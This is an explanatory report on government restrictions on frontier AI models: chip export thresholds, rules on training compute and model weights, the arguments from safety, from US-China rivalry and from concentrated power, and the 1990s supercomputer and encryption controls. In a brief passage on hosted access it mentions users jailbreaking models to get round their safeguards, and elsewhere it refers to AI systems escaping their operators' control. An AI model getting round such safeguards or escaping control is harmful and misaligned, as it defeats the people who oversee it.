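# Restrictions on frontier AI models: the arguments from government control of computing and from the US-China race

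## What is being restricted, and the arguments on each side

Restrictions on frontier AI models are government measures that limit who may build, buy, use or release the most capable AI systems. They include export licences for advanced chips, rules for very large training runs, and reviews of new models before public release. Li (2026) wrote in *AI's new gatekeepers* that by mid-2026 governments increasingly wanted a say in when developers release such models and who may use them. The US Commerce Department went furthest on June 12, 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

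A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. This standard changes as models improve, so a rule based on it covers a different set of systems each year. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and lists the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other developers. US officials call a model a "covered frontier model" if it falls under the pre-release review they set up in 2026. A "trusted partner" is an organisation that may use a new model before the public can.

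### Export licences and the law behind them

The main American tool is export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury runs sanctions, and Commerce licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips and models are dual-use, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles them.

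BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and administers the licences. It can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" requirement, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the system going for years by declaring a national emergency. The 2018 Act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, contains support for nearly every side of the present dispute. Congress wanted controls to preserve American military superiority and to keep dangerous items away from terrorists, weapons programmes and people who would sabotage critical infrastructure. It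 also told officials to keep checking whether the controls damage American technological leadership, and it acknowledged that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective for items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere. Officials may use the power only to further all these objectives, which is difficult when the objectives conflict.

If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, US law treats that as an export to the colleague's home country, even if the code never leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance. It covers only a "release", which BIS's *Part 734* defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Sharing object code, the compiled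 form of a program that a machine runs, is not a deemed export. The regulations also do not cover "published" software and technology, meaning anything the public can get and freely pass on, apart from narrow exceptions such as some encryption software and files for making guns.

### Four places to restrict a model

A government can step in at the chips, at the training, at the finished weights, or at access and release.

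Chips come first because frontier models need so much compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Chips are also the easiest thing to police, because they are physical objects with a seller, a buyer and a shipping record. Officials can license sales and prosecute smugglers. BIS also claims authority over some chips made abroad, if the foreign factory depends on specified American technology. Companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or, less obviously, by paying a data centre in another country to run their calculations, so that no chip moves. According to Timewell, a Japanese firm that tracks these rules, BIS said in 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not an export, so the provider need not ask a customer's nationality. A bill to control remote access has passed the House of Representatives twice and stalled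 in the Senate both times.

Controlling training means controlling a process, and data centre operators are the ones in a position to see it. In January 2025 BIS set a threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute as a rough proxy for ability, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train a model of that size was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it, and to make sure that someone got a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Even in force, the rule could do little about a developer with its own data centre in its own country. An operation count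 also misses developers who get more from less compute, for example through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a computer file, and whoever has the file can run the model. A government can forbid a developer to export the file, but the developer's own security staff have to prevent its theft, and a thief needs to succeed only once. The January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models anywhere in the world. Whether that control still applies is somewhat unclear, though the difference is probably small for a developer. BIS still printed it in its regulations in April 2026, the Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions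 Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes it as unenforced.

That rule never covered open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Anyone with enough computing power can then use it however they like, including for cyber attacks, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The biggest models need specialised hardware, so chip controls still limit their use somewhat, but they don't limit the use of models small enough to run on a personal device.

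People mostly use the best American models through hosted access, meaning the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. In Reddie's account, foreign users get access to a capability without possessing the technology. Only the developer, or a firm reselling its service, can see who is using the model, so a government that wants to restrict access has to work through companies. But users can lie about who they are or go through another firm's product built on the same model. They can also "jailbreak" the model by finding prompts that get round its safeguards, or distil it by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

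Reddie thinks physical goods are hard to regulate, software is harder, and hosted capabilities are perhaps harder still. That ranking seems right if the aim is to separate permitted users from forbidden ones. It seems wrong if the aim is to stop all use, because a developer can switch off a hosted model but not one that users have downloaded.

Existing law does not clearly address any of this. Reading a model's answer on a screen reveals neither weights nor source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay questions whether it amounts to a "release". Just Security considers a narrower case, in which a user in China gets an American model to produce controlled technical data, and concludes that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that deployed the model.

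A government's last chance to act on a model before the public has it is at release, when officials can ask the developer to wait while they or trusted partners examine it. This depends on the developer coming forward and on the review covering the right models. The American review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, although those are the models nobody can withdraw after a mistake.

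### Safety and national advantage are different reasons

Officials tend to give "national security" as the ground for a restriction, and the phrase covers two quite separate worries.

One worry is safety. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes, distinguishes misuse from malfunction. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by hacking or by making chemical or biological weapons. Malfunction includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. The other worry is that a rival country will catch up.

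The safety and advantage reasons for restricting a model differ in whom the restriction should bind. The safety reason supports limits on everyone, including domestic developers, because a criminal in Ohio can misuse a model as easily as one abroad, and a system that escapes its operators' control is no safer if those operators are American. It also allows wide access again once the safeguards are good enough. The advantage reason supports limits on foreigners, or on one country's nationals, and provides no grounds for lifting them while the rivalry lasts. It may even favour faster development at home. A ban based on nationality fits the safety reason badly, since it shuts out a security researcher in London but not a criminal in Ohio.

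The two reasons also differ in how much delay they require. A delay of a few weeks can fully achieve the safety goal if software companies use the time to repair the flaws a model has found, but a lead of a few weeks over China is of very little use.

### Three arguments

The case for denial is the advantage argument:

1. The country with the most capable AI gains a military and economic edge.
2. A rival that cannot get American chips or models cannot soon make or buy equivalents.
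3. Denial costs the United States less than it costs the rival.
4. So denial preserves the American lead.

Evidence can test the claim that rivals lack substitutes. The usual measure is the capability gap, the number of months by which one group's best model trails another's on a common measure. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, a figure that Hedlin (2026) cites in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is also a rough guide to the gap between the US and China. But the argument holds only if the controls have made the gap wider than it would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe what it would have been without them. A gap of four to seven months could therefore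 mean that the controls have worked well or that they have had no effect.

Opponents of limits on American companies rely on the race-cost argument:

1. The American lead over China is small enough that a few lost months could end it.
2. Limits on American developers slow their progress by a meaningful amount.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable drag.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the limits prevent.
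5. So the United States should not impose the limits.

The premise to test here is that limits slow progress, and that depends on whether they delay releases or development. A company that has to hold back a finished model for a month loses revenue and some user feedback, but its researchers can keep training the next model. A limit on training, or on the chips a company may buy, affects development directly. Late releases alone therefore don't show that progress has slowed, though lost revenue could slow it if the losses lasted long enough to shrink the budget for compute. The claim that China develops AI without restraint can also be checked. Webster points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

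The concentration argument concerns power inside a country more than rivalry between countries:

1. Advanced AI is becoming a resource that businesses, armies and political campaigns cannot do without.
2. Whoever decides who may use it can reward friends and punish opponents.
3. Restrictions give that decision to a few people whom courts, legislators and the public cannot effectively check.
4. So restrictions create dangerous power.

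The lack of checks is the part of the argument that can be tested, by looking at whether officials publish their criteria, whether a company can appeal a refusal, and whether similar models get similar treatment. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves the Democrats out. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override, rather than abolish the power. This proposal addresses the claim about missing checks but not the rest of the argument.

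### The same race, used both ways

The advantage and race-cost arguments share almost the same premise, that the US is in a contest with China and the lead matters. The advantage argument concludes that America should keep its technology from foreigners, while the race-cost argument concludes that it should leave its own developers alone. These positions are compatible, and many people in Washington seem to hold both, but they conflict when a measure that restricts foreigners also burdens Americans. A ban on chip sales to China, for example, also deprives American sellers of customers, and an order aimed at foreign users can end up shutting out Americans.

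The disagreement is even clearer over open-weight models. Hedlin uses the race to argue for *more* sharing, saying the United States should promote its own safer open-weight models or cede the global ecosystem to China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes what that might look like, with Chinese companies giving away the weights, selling products around them and profiting from the resulting dependence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *White House Official* (2025). Less than a year later, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, found the US and Chinese governments both preparing to restrict these models. Washington wanted to protect investment in American models, while Beijing was considering export limits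 on Chinese ones. An appeal to the race therefore settles little unless someone specifies which flow of technology helps which side, and by how much.

Most of the concentration argument also applies to company executives, not only to government officials. Without government restrictions, a company still decides who gets a hosted model, at what price and how early. Reddie observes that regulating use turns firms into "de facto gatekeepers" with commercial incentives that may not match the public's. A firm that no government regulates has the same control with less oversight. The argument therefore supports comparing the checks on governments (elections, courts and legislatures) with those on companies (competitors, customers and shareholders). Competition is a real check when several companies sell models of similar quality, but a weak one if a single company pulls far ahead.

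Once a model's weights are published, neither governments nor companies can control who gets the model, which is much of the appeal of publishing for people who fear concentrated power. It also means that no one can withhold the model from people who might misuse it. The largest models still need many chips to run, so some of the power moves to whoever owns the data centres.

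## Export controls on supercomputers and encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to keep supercomputers and strong encryption from its adversaries. It had greatly relaxed both sets of controls by 2006, so their results partly test whether denying technology to rivals preserves a lead.

### A speed limit for computers

A supercomputer is a machine much faster than most others of its day, so a law restricting supercomputers has to set a speed threshold. The US government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating that engineers calculated from a machine's design instead of timing it on real work. Exporters needed a licence for machines rated above the threshold. The main worry was nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that a country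 that had already tested nuclear weapons could combine its test data with a fast computer and improve them with fewer visible explosions.

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a Stanford University study to help them choose a speed threshold for export controls. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls make sense only if important military problems need fast computers, hostile countries can work on those problems, and the machines have features that make them controllable. They used these conditions to define a range for the threshold. The bottom was the speed below which nobody could realistically control sales, because the machines were small, easy to upgrade and available from too many dealers. The top was the speed at which important military applications began. If the bottom rose above the top, no sensible threshold would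 remain.

Goodman and colleagues estimated that in mid-1995 export controls could be enforced only on computers above 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). They found clusters of military applications starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. They expected the minimum enforceable level to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, so by their forecast, controls would no longer be able to restrict computers for either cluster within about five years.

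The government drew heavily on this study for its January 1996 rules, which sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that Washington considered a proliferation risk, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Most of the values below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the 1993 figure comes from Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*.

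| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Official definition of a supercomputer |
| 1993 | 2,000 | New definition, as announced |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition after objections from Japan and the US arms control agency |
| January 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Military / civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Military (from early 2000) / civilian buyers in tier 3 |
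| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

That is a nearly thousandfold increase. Ordinary desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

### The Power Mac G4

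For about five months after Apple released the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999, the desktop computer fell under export rules meant for supercomputers. TechJunkie, a consumer technology site, rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. At the time, exporters had to notify Commerce before sending anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. President Clinton had decided in July to raise that level to 6,500, but a 1997 law gave Congress six months to review the change, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999). The same document noted that American companies were planning to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000.

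Apple used the export controls on its G4 computer to advertise it. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the advertisement, in which the narrator says the government has classified a personal computer as a weapon and calls Pentium PCs "harmless". Apple also told customers that the law prohibited it from exporting the G4 to over 50 countries.

This was an exaggeration for most civilian buyers. Under the July decision, a civilian customer in China could buy a machine of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence if Commerce got advance notice and no agency objected within ten days. Military buyers did need a licence. But a ten-day wait is an obstacle when the product is a desktop computer, and the 1997 law also required Commerce to verify every such machine after delivery. Officials could not keep up with these checks even for supercomputers. They had a backlog of more than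 700 checks by January 2002, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

### Thresholds that followed the market

Buyers could also get round the limit by linking ordinary computers together, which engineers call clustering. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), said that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence threshold was 28,000. GAO called the export control system ineffective for this reason. Its experts added that clusters were harder to run than to build, since operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do on a single large machine.

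Officials increasingly based the threshold on what manufacturers were about to ship. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. They later chose 190,000 MTOPS because an industry coalition told them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one of the ten companies named in the President's justification was making such a server.

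Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure was based on the market and what the administration thought it could control, not on military usefulness. Machines at or below that speed could do 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing, and an Energy Department study had concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. The government was therefore no longer holding back most of the machines that mattered militarily, only the few it thought it could still control.

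In 2006 Commerce replaced the MTOPS formula. The old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips had become very good at, and could overstate their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, and multiplied the result by 0.9 for specialised vector processors and 0.3 for others. With the threshold at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary cluster computer above 2.5 trillion. The fix was reasonable but came more than ten years after Goodman and colleagues had warned about the old measure.

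### Did the supercomputer controls work?

The evidence supports the controls more than the story of the G4 suggests. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found few foreign substitutes. It put China's supercomputers at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, although China claimed 13,000 for its newest. Observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West. Japan and Germany made comparable machines but had similar export rules. A companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), criticized Goodman and colleagues for offering no empirical evidence that machines below their lower threshold were uncontrollable.

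GAO did not show that the controls had caused the gap. Russia's computer makers also suffered from economic trouble and a lack of customers. Some computers also got past the controls. Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and its chief executive said the company had not known what the customer was. IBM's East European subsidiary pleaded guilty in a separate case and paid $8.5 million. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", which seems about right.

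Estimates of the commercial damage varied with their source. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, reported that the controls still in place after 1993 cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. GAO, which had no commercial stake, asked the exporters, and none could name a sale in a tier 3 country lost to a foreign vendor. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because an American company refused a licence can lose a sale even if no foreign vendor makes it.

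The most disputed case was a supercomputer that Cray wanted to sell to India. Cray applied for a licence in 1990, and the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had built its own machine. Johnston reports that trade advocates called this a horror story because India then marketed its machine in competition with Cray's. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had held up Indian nuclear weapons work. Both claims could be true, since denying a rival technology can slow it for several years and also give it a reason to start its own industry.

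### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, the legal catalogue of weapons, partly because the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to continue reading foreign communications.

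In 1992 the software industry and the NSA agreed on quick approval for exported products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used machines at his institute to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

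Selling two versions was a nuisance, so some companies gave Americans the weak one as well, which reduced security at home. The damage also outlasted the rule. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make some then-current browsers and websites use leftover export-grade encryption.

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 to try to resolve the conflict. The chip gave telephones strong 80-bit encryption that police could decrypt. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the chip also sent that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

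Clipper was voluntary, and few people outside government wanted it. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked the extra block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try up to 65,536 fake blocks until one passed, then make strongly encrypted calls that police could not decrypt. The public objection was closer to the concentration argument, because Clipper would have given two agencies the means to decrypt everyone's calls.

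Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent review. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, came from a committee that included former intelligence and law enforcement officials as well as people from industry. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government put no limits on encryption inside the United States, allow easy export of products with 56-bit keys, and relax export controls further over time without ending them. It also advised the government to test key-holding schemes on itself before pressing them on others.

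The committee considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum for the market that the controls affected, which is not the same as lost sales. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of American computer company chief executives, had warned that as much as $60 billion in yearly revenue could be at risk by 2000. Its members stood to gain from looser controls, and its estimate was a forecast for a market that barely existed yet.

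The evidence of foreign substitutes was firmer. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Network Associates, which sold encryption software and so also had an interest in the outcome, took part through its research laboratory. A count of products is also weak evidence of their quality or sales. But the basic methods were in textbooks, and foreign programmers could implement them without buying anything from Americans.

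### Bernstein and the end of the encryption controls

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a form of speech and that a licence requirement is censorship before publication. A federal district judge agreed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also agreed, by two votes to one. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein v. United States* put pressure on the government but left no binding appeals ruling.

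Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most of the world after a single technical review. Embargoed countries remained off limits. Programmers could post open source code online if they told the government where to find it.

By then the control had already failed for published software. Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, but no prosecution could have reversed the spread. The rules also exempted printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters legally shipped the source code of a later version to Europe in printed form, and volunteers there scanned it and rebuilt the program.

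### What carries over to AI

Open-weight models are in much the same position as PGP, except that running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. Bernstein's legal argument applies less well to them. Nobody can read billions of model weights as an expression of ideas, the way people read source code, so a court might well treat the two differently.

Fixed thresholds are a problem again. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that static limits on today's AI chips quickly become outdated as the market changes, which forces repeated changes to the rules. Buyers who cannot get the best chips can also still link a larger number of weaker ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

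Faster ordinary computers undermine some restrictions more than others, depending on the restriction's purpose. Simulating a particular warhead takes a roughly fixed amount of computing, so a control on that task fails once ordinary machines are fast enough. A safety restriction on AI has the same weakness, because a model able to help with a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear, while the cost of building one like it falls. A restriction meant to preserve an advantage only has to keep the rival behind. A threshold that rises with the frontier could in principle do that, even after ordinary computers match the supercomputers of a decade earlier.

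Hosted models have no real equivalent in the 1990s. Telecomlive's *As Anthropic's AI models face 'export ban', here's when an Apple Computer* compared the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic with the G4 episode, but Apple, unlike Anthropic, could not turn off its product once a customer had it. Although cutting off access does not recover answers that users have already saved, it makes restrictions on hosted models much easier to enforce than either of the 1990s controls, and much easier to reverse if they turn out to be a mistake.

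## US limits on AI chip exports since 2022

Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. As with the supercomputer rules of the 1990s, officials set a numerical threshold and manufacturers design products to fit just under it. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, a Californian company. Its graphics processing units, or GPUs, do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires.

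### The October 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to plan military operations, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and monitor its citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which goods had a military purpose. The rule therefore required a licence to sell such chips to any buyer in China, and officials would deny applications by default. It also restricted the machines for making advanced chips, since a ban on chips would achieve little if China could soon make its own.

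A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. The speed score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

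Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by the 16 bits gives 4,992, slightly over the limit, and the chip's connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and the same arithmetic speed. It made the same change to its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800. Nvidia could legally export both without a licence because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds.

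BIS put the rule into effect within two weeks. It later defended the haste by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. Those buyers still had a year to stockpile A800s and H800s.

### The formula for total processing performance

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, notes that the revision removed the connection-speed test, the one that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that total processing performance (TPP) replaced the old speed measure. The formula is:

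TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The A100 does 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before. Manufacturers usually advertise operations rather than steps, so TPP is usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers can advertise by using a shortcut that skips zeros.

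| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The revision kept 4,800 as the main threshold and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, meaning its area was about 270 square millimetres or less. Together, three such chips would reach the main threshold with about as much silicon as one A100.

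BIS also created a lower tier, because it thought weaker chips were still useful for training military AI. According to Export Compliance Daily, this tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither set of criteria.

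The H20 had about 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed, which made it a poor chip for training, but it was good for running models. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20's memory was faster than the H800's, and the formula didn't count memory speed.

The revision also required a licence for these chips wherever in the world a company headquartered in China wanted to install them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models in their own data centres abroad, but they could still rent time in data centres owned by others.

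### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to decide how much AI computing power nearly every country could buy. Its rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, put countries into three groups. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the rule's stated aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions.

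The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost without limit, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

Middle-group countries could get more chips in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the quota. A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company from a middle-group country that met strict security standards could apply to install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also build abroad outside the quotas, but had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United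 States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights by requiring a licence to export those of the largest closed models. Limits on chips would do little if a rival could copy the weights of a model trained on them. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that a licence requirement would serve no purpose when anyone could download a stronger model.

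Allies objected to how the rule ranked them. It put ten members of the European Union in the top group but not the other 17, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia would have lost sales, but whatever its motives, a country that cannot buy as many American chips as it wants has a reason to look for Chinese ones. This argument was weaker in early 2025 because China had very few to sell. In June 2025, a top American official estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for use in China.

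BIS announced the withdrawal in May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule therefore never operated, and nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked. The text stayed in BIS's regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Developers therefore do not need a licence under that rule to send weights abroad.

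### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration first tightened the limits, telling Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, and in July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences.

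In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. AMD, a smaller American rival, agreed to the same terms for a similar chip. The deal raised legal problems, because the 2018 export control act forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also made little sense as security policy, because the payments would not reduce any help the chips gave the Chinese military. A better defence of the sales was that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers from Huawei.

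The Chinese government seems to have agreed with that assessment. It summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20 allowed hidden access, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025, Trump went much further, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and would pay 25 percent of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and more than three times that of the A100, which only just met the original rule's threshold. Nvidia was to route the chips through the United States and pay a tariff there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In principle,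 taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

The rule followed in January (Federal Register, 2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule mentions by name, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the limit is once again just above an existing product. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over it. The seller had to certify that exports would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples. Shipments of a chip to China also could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, which is a high limit for a chip that sells well there.

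Very few chips were delivered for months. In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more Chinese companies had permission to buy but deliveries were still negligible, and that both governments were scrutinising the trade. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received the first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing had begun issuing its own import licences. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips could not enter mainland China.

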